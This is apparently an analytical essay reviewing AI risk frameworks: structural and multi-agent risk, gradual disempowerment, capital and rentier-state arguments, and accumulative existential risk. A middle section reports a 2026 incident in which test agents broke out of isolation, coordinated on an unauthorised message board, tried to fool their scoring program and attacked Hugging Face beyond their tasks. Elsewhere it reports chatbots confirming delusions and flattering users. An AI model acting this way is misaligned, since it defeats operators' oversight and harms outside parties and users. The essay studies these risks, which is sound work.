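Shah and colleagues then put structural risks out of scope. They explain that the category is much bigger than the others, that each risk in it often needs its own approach, and that an AI developer is poorly placed to create the norms and institutions that would help. They also leave out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones rare. They still expect some of their work to help with structural risks. For example, if developers can train models to follow any given target, governments can set rules for model behavior even when the rules are hard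 to state precisely.

The reasons are sensible for a plan about technical research at one company, but they mean that the plan has a heading for structural risks and no measures against them. It defines these risks and explains why someone else has to deal with them. For misuse, the plan includes tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on access, monitoring, and attempts by specialist teams to defeat the safeguards.

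### Multi-agent risk as a subject of its own

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework devoted entirely to interactions between AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report, and its contributors came from universities and several AI companies. The report argues that solving the problems of individual systems won't be enough, because agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests differ, and small errors can compound as they pass through a network.

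The framework has three failure modes, which depend on the agents' goals and on whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. Agents may have private information or be unable to make credible promises. Small changes may spread through a network, and agents that adapt to one another may create dangerous feedback loops. Competition may select for bad behaviour. A group of agents may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has, and may be open to attacks that would not work on a single agent.

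The production web does not fit neatly into any one failure mode. Company boards that all want to slow down but can't agree to do so are an example of conflict. But the automated companies cooperate very well, and nobody objects to their trade until it harms people outside it. Selection by competition is the closest match among the risk factors. Hammond and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger's 2020 work to support the claim that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict. They clearly draw on that line of thought, but their framework is mainly about how agents treat one another.

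Unlike the other frameworks, the MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from existing lists. Its page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the database links each risk to its source, with quotations and page numbers, and classifies it by cause and by domain. *The AI risk repository* lists TASRA as a source, so diffusion of responsibility could enter the database through it. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025, bringing the total to more than 1,700 categories. In a collection this large, the fact that a risk has a category doesn't show that anyone considers it important.

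| Framework | Year | Heading or sub-item | Story or earlier work it draws on | Tests or remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | 2023 | Main heading: "diffusion of responsibility" | Retells the production web; cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Regulation, worldwide oversight, a new technical discipline |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2023 | Main heading: "AI race"; enfeeblement is a sub-item | Its own story of an autonomous economy; an earlier paper on natural selection | Six policy suggestions |
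| Shah and colleagues | 2025 | Main heading: "structural risks" | Assigns Critch and Krueger's multi-multi failures to it | Out of scope |
| Hammond and colleagues | 2025 | The whole framework | Cites Critch and Krueger | Experiments, research directions, calls for multi-agent tests |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, version 4 | 2025 | Entries in a database, classified by cause and domain | Includes TASRA among its sources | Records risks from other lists |

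### Tests and remedies

A new heading matters more if people then measure the risk, test for it or reduce it. Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms somewhat as governments regulate food and drugs. They also want an institution to monitor the whole algorithmic economy and assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. That is the right thing to assess for a production web, but they don't explain how to do it. The most concrete quantity they discuss is computing power, which companies could report when their use exceeds a certain level. These reports would show where large systems are running, but not whether people still control what the systems do.

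Hendrycks and colleagues suggest safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of important decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AI. They suggest that countries with nuclear weapons make clear that a person will always decide whether to launch, which applies directly to the false alarm. None of the six suggestions is specifically about keeping skills that people no longer need at work, although human oversight would preserve some of them.

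Multi-agent risk has led to more practical work. Hammond and colleagues complained that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and they proposed research directions for each failure mode and risk factor. Their own case studies include agents that fail to coordinate while driving, falsehoods and bias that spread through networks of AI systems, and agents that attack their overseers without instruction. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of agents for collusion, cites both their framework and the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers managing the risks of AI agents and includes "multi-agent stability" as one of three principles for testing and deployment.

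This work mostly suits cases where someone is in charge. The Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* warns that safe agents can form an unsafe group, and offers guidance for organisations that control the set-up of every agent involved. Such an organisation can run a trial, read the logs and change the rules. Nobody has this control over a production web, because its companies have different owners and may operate in different countries. The new headings have therefore led to tests for groups of agents, but they have produced much less on the risk that competition between the agents' owners will push people out of decisions.

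### Whether "structural" is a leftover category

A sceptic can object that structural risk is merely whatever remains after misuse and accidents, and the frameworks provide some support for this. Critch and Russell define diffusion of responsibility by the absence of an accountable group, and describe it as a hedge in case their other five types don't cover everything. Shah and colleagues define structural risks by what would not have prevented them. They also say that they group risks that call for similar remedies, but report that each structural risk often needs its own, so structural risks hardly count as a group by that standard.

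The boundary is also unclear, because nearly every disaster involves incentives as well as someone's error. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague edges. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly to Boeing's rivalry with Airbus, which led it to rush an updated aircraft to market, and so discuss them under the AI race. Shah, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, calls the same crashes accidents for which people rightly or wrongly blame Boeing.

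Shah's comment also contains a reply to the objection. He takes "structural" to suggest that the problem lay in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This gives the word a distinct meaning, but a narrower one than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. They include the Uber crash, where one can blame the engineers for switching off the brake and still ask why they felt they had to.

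Zwetsloot and Dafoe have a better reply, because they say what to look for. They ask whether a technology makes defensive moves look like attacks, sets private gain against public harm, or makes a competition seem winner-take-all. Researchers can investigate each of these without first ruling out misuse and accidents. The remedies also all require many actors to change together, as states did under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. So structural risk is more than a leftover category when the term refers to a kind of cause. The objection is stronger against frameworks that list structural risk beside misuse and accidents as if each disaster had only one kind of cause.

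### Headings for the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

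The investigation had limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says any other removal important to the conclusions is disclosed there.

Among Hammond and colleagues' failure modes, "collusion" fits best, if it covers agents that are supposed to work separately as well as those supposed to compete. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This also matches the risk factor of abilities that emerge in a group. Testing a single agent would have revealed neither the cooperation nor the group's abilities.

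Under DeepMind's plan, the incident counts mainly as misalignment, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Whether it is also structural depends on what counts as one system. Correcting one of the 700 agents would probably have changed little. But many of them were copies of the same few models, so retraining one model could have changed the behaviour of hundreds of agents.

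TASRA would not place the incident under diffusion of responsibility, because one company ran all the agents. "Bigger than expected" is closer, since it includes research systems with effects outside the laboratory, but TASRA's tree is for harm to a whole society and this attack was much smaller. In the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, the agents' attempts to obtain a passing score without doing the task belong under rogue AIs, and the failure to isolate the agents under organizational risks.

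By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, too, the attack looks less like a structural risk, because OpenAI alone could have prevented it with better isolation. There could still be an earlier structural cause, as in the Uber case, if competition led the company to run the test before its safeguards were ready. METR did not investigate the commercial pressures on OpenAI, only what the agents did. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves in large numbers against their operator's wishes, but weak evidence for the production web, where many owners each have a reason to let their systems carry on.

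## Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could replace people in the economy, in culture and in the running of states until people permanently lost their influence over all three. This would not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated attempt to seize power. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by itself, but in the future the paper describes, no single company or government could prevent the outcome, even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked.

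The paper appeared in January 2025, and one of its six authors is David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch. It uses the word "alignment" more broadly than most work on AI does. Any system, whether a computer program or an institution, is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
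2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
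5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others.
6. If the systems become increasingly misaligned, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Christiano's Part I is an earlier version of the fourth claim, and a production web would be an extreme case of an economy that no longer relies on people. Kulveit and colleagues put no probability on any of the claims, and they leave for future research the question of how much automation would be too much.

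### What institutions need from people

Voting, striking, boycotting a company and giving to charity are *explicit* ways of steering an institution. *Implicit alignment* is the benefit people get because an institution can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think that the implicit kind matters more and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a cup of coffee as its example for the economy. Farmers, drivers and baristas produce it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mostly because they earn money from their own work. Nobody has to decide that the economy should supply people with coffee. If AI did the work, customers would no longer earn wages to spend. Companies would still have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, run it day and night, and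 avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with employees. Expecting automation also helps bring it about, because people are less willing to train for jobs that may disappear, and companies then have fewer skilled people to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on evolutionary theory to analyze culture. Ideas and customs spread at different rates. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and craft skills do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now they have needed people to spread them, which roughly limited the harm, since a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. That limit weakens if AI systems write stories, recommend them and increasingly make up their audience.

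The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other developers' models adopt the same persona. Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so it is not yet an example of culture spreading without human involvement.

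States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on political history to argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing armies. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. AI could take over much of this work and help governments detect protests before they grow. As AI systems draft and interpret more of the law, citizens may need AI just to find out what the law is.

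Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. AI profits could provide similar income. A rentier state doesn't need to tax its citizens, so they have less reason to take part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

In *relative disempowerment*, the milder form, people may live better than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, the more severe form, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

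| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but AI systems make most decisions and use most resources | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | Human art flourishes as a small part of a mostly AI-made culture | People can no longer follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services are good and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for the substance of policy | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat, and they can't resist |

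The paper's example of relative disempowerment in culture is Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries they live in. The example shows that a culture can flourish and still have little influence. It also shows that relative disempowerment can begin in very different ways, since Indigenous peoples lost their influence largely through conquest.

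### Taxes and the shifted burden

A natural reply is that one institution can make up for the failure of another. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute resources to those who lose their jobs.

Kulveit discusses replies like this in a blog post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. When he says that automation will reduce people's economic power, people reply that the state will redistribute. When he says that the state will need its citizens less, they reply that democratic culture will restrain it, and when he says that culture may drift too, they suggest an economic or political fix. He finds each answer reasonable on its own. But all three systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time, and each answer depends more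 heavily on an institution that is itself weakening.

An invented example shows how this works for redistribution. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60, and the government taxes all income at 25%. AI then triples output to 300, while income from work falls by half to 30. The government responds by paying households 40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
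| Income from work | 60 | 30 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 75 |
| Tax paid on work | 15 | 7.5 |
| Work's share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |
| Government payment to households | 0 | 40 |
| Household income before tax | 60 | 70 |
| Government payment as a share of that income | 0% | 57% |

Households are better off, and the government can easily afford the payment, which leaves it 35 for everything else, compared with 25 before. But the government now depends much less on workers. In the first economy, workers who stopped working would have deprived it of 60% of its revenue directly, and of much of the rest because the machines needed operators. In the second, a strike would cost it only 10% of its revenue, while it can take away more than half of a household's income by ending a single programme. Redistribution solved the economic problem but made people more dependent on the state's goodwill, which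 is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by shifting the burden.

The example leaves out households' income from capital. If they also received 30 in dividends after the change, the government payment would be 40% of their income instead of 57%. The example also treats people who depend on the state as powerless. Many pensioners get most of their income from the state, yet few politicians dare to cut it. Their votes protect them, as *How to Count AIs* would predict. But pensioners share their country with working relatives, and with soldiers and officials who will one day be pensioners themselves, so their case doesn't show what would happen in a state that needs hardly anyone's work.

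The paper's fifth claim, which is more general than this example, is that influence passes between the economy, culture and the state whether or not it benefits people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same to weaken the rules and customs that would slow them down. That would make them richer and better able to weaken those rules and customs further.

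These routes work in the other direction too, since governments did eventually restrict tobacco. Kulveit and colleagues still expect the harmful direction to win because the incentives in all three systems already point the same way. AI companies oppose some regulation to protect future profits, states compete with each other on AI, and some people who have intense relationships with chatbots are trying to reduce the stigma. This makes it plausible that the systems will weaken together, but it doesn't show that the damage would spread faster than people could repair it. That depends partly on whether they would notice in time.

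### Whether institutions were ever aligned

Markets have supported slavery and still support human trafficking, and states have murdered their own citizens, so the first claim is easy to attack. Kulveit and colleagues mention several such cases themselves, and claim only that institutions are aligned to some degree and that AI threatens the mechanisms responsible. They add that even the worst regimes needed people, who kept some influence over them, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

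This is enough to defend the first claim, but the same history counts against the second. Plantation owners relied completely on the labour of enslaved people and did not serve those people's interests at all. An institution's reliance on people seems to protect them only when they can withhold what it needs. A commenter on Kulveit's blog post brought up Belarus, where people protested in the streets after Alexander Lukashenko "was 'elected'" and, as far as the commenter could tell, had no effect on the government. Belarus certainly needed workers, but its reliance on their labour was not enough to protect their interests either.

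Another commenter raised the opposite difficulty, that modern economies support many people who produce little and pay little tax, which would be hard to explain if institutions served only those they needed. Someone answered that productive people care about relatives and friends who aren't productive. That is sensible, but it introduces a source of alignment that the second claim leaves out, which is that people with power sometimes look after others because they want to. This motive would remain when labour lost its value, provided that people who care about others were still making the decisions.

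The second claim therefore seems right to say that reliance on people matters, but it probably overstates how much of today's alignment comes from that reliance. If much of the alignment comes from concern for others, automation might do less damage than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Much would then depend on who controls the automated institutions and how many people those in control care about.

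### Whether people would still be needed

The third claim assumes that AI will make people unnecessary. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that it might not, even if AI becomes better at everything. The amount of AI is limited, so it would make sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other jobs to people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people to keep an advantage because people care about other people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cites both and notes Smith's caveat that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to let people starve and use the energy for AI.

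Mohseni then builds a mathematical model to find out how long being needed would protect people. Humans and an AI population bargain over one unit of resources. If humans receive a share *x*, their wellbeing is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and s = 1, so their wellbeing is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. AI raises *s*. If it makes resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

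How much the AI will give up depends on θ, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without humans. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and that they can't do it any damage. It gains from cooperating only if it keeps more than θ. The numbers that follow are invented. At θ = 0.8 the AI could give humans up to 20% of the resources, twice what they need to match their old wellbeing. At θ = 0.93 it would give at most 7%, which is less than the 10% they need. Their wellbeing would then be at most about 0.50, a fifth lower than before AI existed. (This assumes that 7% is enough to keep the human workforce going.)

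People might still accept 7%, since it is the better choice if they expect a breakdown of cooperation to take away more than a fifth of their old wellbeing. The deal would be peaceful and leave both sides better off than no deal, but people would still be worse off than if AI had never been invented. Trade guarantees only that each side does better than it would if bargaining failed.

This condition depends on how well the AI can manage without people, not on how capable it is. If θ reaches 1, people who can't rely on the AI's goodwill can keep their old wellbeing only if they can do serious damage. With the numbers above, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

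The model supports the step from lost reliance to lost bargaining power. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise, which the model doesn't show, and he accepts that people might never stop being useful if new tasks for them keep appearing. The model also gives AI systems preferences of their own, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that drift even when each AI system follows its instructions. Mohseni answers that if AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points to another shared assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption.

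Labour's share of national income is the most direct statistic on whether economies rely on people. Kulveit and colleagues, using long-run national accounts retrieved in December 2024, report that American workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century and that consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Mechanisation over that century did not make the economy noticeably less dependent on human work. This supports what the first two claims say about the present, but it also gives sceptics a reason to expect that AI will be like earlier technology.

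Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the thinking around those tasks to people, while AI may be able to do that thinking too. Their paper includes a curve, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for years as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete. If the economy follows that path, good wages today are a poor guide to later wages. But this makes the third claim hard to test, because both the sceptics and Kulveit and colleagues would expect wages to hold up for now.

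Figures on how widely companies use AI are weaker evidence on the third claim than they may look, because a company can use a great deal of AI and still rely on people. Google says that AI generates three quarters of its new code, for example, but its engineers still approve that code. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. These measures would provide far more direct evidence than adoption figures do.

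### Living from capital

People who can no longer earn wages might live off what they own. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would preserve their power. He compares them to the landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

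Millidge gives five reasons why owners of old wealth lose ground. The kind of capital that is valuable changes, as it did when it shifted from farmland to factories. Owners can't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth happens in new businesses that outsiders can't easily invest in. They can't tell how much each new business is worth, so they accept too little in return for their money and some of the gains go to others. Even small losses of this kind add up. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so shareholders may lose practical control long before they lose their shares.

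If the original owners keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round of growth, their share will have halved after about 70 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners probably keep less than 50% per round, and at 50% they would have an eighth of their original share after three rounds. This reduces their relative power, but not necessarily their wealth. If the economy doubles in each round, owners whose share halves are exactly as rich as before, and owners who lose less than half get richer. Millidge accepts this, and thinks people may well live in great comfort while their share shrinks towards nothing.

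Readers of his post on the forum LessWrong, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, first argued about the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles and estates, and cited the French royals and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples. Another asked for figures on what happened to the typical landowner, which would be better evidence than individual examples.

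A different reader made a more serious objection. The aristocrats lost out to industrialists who were working for themselves. If people solve AI alignment, the AI systems that run their businesses will be working for them. It would be as if aristocrats who owned half of the capital in the industrial revolution also had half of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. AI managers would have no reason to exploit what shareholders don't know, so the gains would go to the owners.

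This seems right, if incomplete, and Millidge partly agrees. He sees little direct commercial reason to build AI agents that act independently of their owners, and he recommends against building them. So his argument is strongest if AI systems can own property or pursue long-term goals of their own. If they can do neither, the leaks go to other people. One of his readers thought commercial pressure would produce such agents anyway, because an employee who can pursue long-term goals is more valuable than one who can't.

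Even perfectly loyal AI would leave most people with little, because most people don't own much. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell describes Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes grow faster than small ones, since the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, and the largest earned unusually high returns. Inequality of incomes is limited as long as most income comes from work, but that limit would disappear if nearly all income came from capital. Capital ownership is therefore a good answer to the worry that humanity as a whole would lose its wealth, but most people would still depend on redistribution.

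### Which rentier states to look at

Oil states differ from one another, which makes the comparison with them less convincing. Norway, for example, receives large oil revenues and is a rich democracy. A forecast on the blog No Set Gauge, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, even uses Norway as the model for a good outcome, "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway" where everyone has a high standard of living.

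Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that a government already accountable to its voters may stay accountable after it stops needing their taxes. Norway is a better precedent for a country that automates with its democratic institutions intact than a monarchy that had oil before it had elections.

Every oil state is only a mild test of the theory, though, because oil can replace taxes but can't teach children, patrol a border or run a ministry. Norway still needs its people for this work, and its citizens still pay income tax. In a state that ran on AI, AI could provide both the revenue and the labor. The variation among rentier states therefore shows that revenue from sources other than citizens doesn't ruin a democracy by itself, but there is no existing state in which to observe what happens when citizens' work isn't needed either.

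The No Set Gauge forecast isn't especially cheerful either. In its version of Norway, people without capital can compete for standing among their friends and neighbours but have no chance of affecting the wider world, and perhaps the wealthy have none either. The essay containing the forecast, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI which replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people and makes the existing powers harder to dislodge. A rich and static Norway would be a case of relative disempowerment, and a reader's view of it will depend on how much they value influence as well as comfort.

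### AI that represents people

Carl Shulman's objection to the production web was that honest AI advisers would warn political leaders before it was too late. A broader version of this objection applies to gradual disempowerment. If people have AI that is as clever as the systems running the economy and acts in their interest, it could follow the markets, read the laws and negotiate for them. Losing their own usefulness would then matter much less.

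Alignment researchers often tell Kulveit that aligned AI will either solve gradual disempowerment later or not exist, in which case everyone is doomed anyway. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he replies that a superhuman adviser would be built by a company or government, and that the more capable the system, the more powerful its maker is likely to be. By the time such advisers exist, weaker AI will already have changed what these institutions want and how much they need the public. An adviser they build may therefore be loyal to someone other than its user.

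This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that alignment means alignment with everybody. But it doesn't show that personal advisers are impossible, because companies compete for customers, and an adviser known to serve its maker first might sell badly. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing "AI delegates" that would represent people's interests accurately and keep up with the competition. So they reject only the assumption that such delegates will appear without effort or political support.

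In a second reply, the essay *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines perfect AI advisers, which act in humanity's best interests and make better decisions than people ever could. People gradually lose skills they now take for granted, and the result resembles a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone judged unable to decide for themselves. On this view, the third claim would hold even if alignment worked, because people who always follow good advice no longer control what happens.

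That goes too far as a general rule. Someone who follows a doctor's advice hasn't lost control of their life if they chose the doctor and could have refused the advice. The worry is justified if people can't refuse without serious losses, or can no longer tell good advice from bad. Kulveit considers it a caricature to describe the plan as keeping humans in control by having them do whatever the AI recommends. He also accepts that better thinking may solve the problem.

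A third group of critics accepts the objection but thinks it changes who is disempowered. One commenter on the blog post argued that if each AI system is aligned with its owner, a few people with enhanced abilities will decide the future, rather than humanity as a whole. The same commenter argued that companies have little reason to give AI systems rights that would make them more expensive. Another commenter trusted no one with that much power, expecting the competition for it to change the winners until they no longer wanted what they had originally sought. Kulveit and colleagues treat this concentration of power as a separate danger from power passing to AI, although the two might look much the same to everyone outside the small group.

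### What chatbot users approve of

The cultural part of the argument has some evidence from real use. Kulveit and colleagues cite Porter and Machery (2024), which found that readers couldn't distinguish AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. This bears on the third claim by showing that AI can replace people in one kind of cultural work, though not who would steer the resulting culture.

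A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examines how AI affects its users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Its first two authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used AI models to filter and rate the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages. When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of the human ones on a four-level scale.

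Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. For example, a conversation has severe potential for distorting reality if the chatbot confirms a delusion. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

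| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The right-hand column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the middle one. Its figures are probably too low, since people don't usually come back to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice.

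These rates are low, roughly one conversation in 1,300 for the most common severe problem, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of them. In some conversations, the chatbot told users they were right to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, and some who sent them later said things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential for such problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

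Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. A *preference model*, a program that developers train to predict which answers people will like and then use to train chatbots, also sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. These findings are the study's best evidence for the fourth claim. A chatbot that learns from immediate approval has some incentive to flatter people and decide for them, and it may follow that incentive more consistently than a human adviser would. However, Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, that people may sincerely want to hand over some decisions.

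The share of user-rated conversations that were problematic also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. It's unclear why, but different people may have started to submit ratings, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

None of this measures whether people are losing influence over institutions. Someone misled by a chatbot may still have a job, a vote and savings, and a society may stop needing people even if they are perfectly clear about their values. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two problems might be linked. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects the users' values poorly, then a growing share of important work will reflect human values poorly. The study found conditions that could lead to this in a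 small fraction of private conversations, but it didn't examine whether such teams win or what their work is like.

### Whether the result would be a catastrophe

The sixth claim must connect misaligned institutions to a permanent loss for humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two conditions, that people have lost their effective influence and that they have no realistic way to regain it. Relative disempowerment meets the first condition by definition, but it meets the second only if people can't use their remaining wealth and formal rights to reverse the process.

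Some critics accept that people will lose most of their influence and don't mind. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a future in which humans and AIs share power peacefully and both benefit. In the discussion of Millidge's post, one reader argued that many aristocrats individually prospered from industrialisation and came to value other people's freedom more than their class's dominance. Humans might similarly come to regard advanced AIs as people who deserve a say. Another reader replied that whoever takes over is usually pleased about it, and that what matters is whether the AIs would care about humans.

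For this group the disagreement is about values. Kulveit and colleagues count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's living standards fall, because people could no longer direct resources towards the ends they choose. Someone who thinks AIs could have equally worthwhile ends will see less of a loss, but this is reassuring only if the AIs really have such ends. Much of the activity in the paper's scenario is computation that serves no purpose any human would recognise. If that computation benefits neither humans nor machines, the sixth claim is much harder to dismiss.

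The paper's argument for the further step to extinction is short. People need a lot of land, energy and food, which may be put to other uses in an economy that doesn't need people. Mohseni cites a counterargument by Barnett (2024) that AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. This is a reason to doubt that AI would deliberately attack people, but they could also starve because farmland was more profitable when used for something else. That would happen only if their capital, their governments' transfers and any AI working for them all failed to secure them a small share of a very large economy. The sixth claim is therefore most plausible for relative disempowerment and considerably weaker for extinction.

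## Accumulated harms and whether society would correct course

In gradual disempowerment, institutions can run smoothly while they stop serving people. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another slow route to existential catastrophe, in which AI weakens institutions until they break. Neither route ends in catastrophe if people notice the danger and change course in time, so both arguments depend on a claim about how societies respond to harm.

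### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024; journal version in *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is that a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or leaves humanity in a decline it can't recover from. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI build up and make society less resilient "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

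Researchers usually treat most of the smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, as ethical problems. People often keep these separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said that the ethical concerns raised by Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides how ethical harms can grow into existential risks. She compares the harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are minor individually but not in total.

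Kasirzadeh's argument comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance can grow as it spreads from part to part, as when a failed power station overloads its neighbours. If the disturbance pushes the system past a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military. She argues that a superintelligence could reach nearly all of society at once, and each gain would make its next one easier. Ordinary AI systems do more limited damage, each in its own area, but the damage interacts, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

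An invented model shows how lost resilience differs from visible damage. Let S be how well a society's institutions work, from 0 to 100. AI does a fixed amount of damage every year, and people repair

0.2 × S × (100 − S) / 100

points a year. The term 100 − S is there because people repair more when there is more to fix, and S is there because a broken government can't repair much. Starting from 100, S falls until repair equals damage, and then it stays level. After a sudden shock S climbs back, unless the shock has taken it so low that repair can't keep up.

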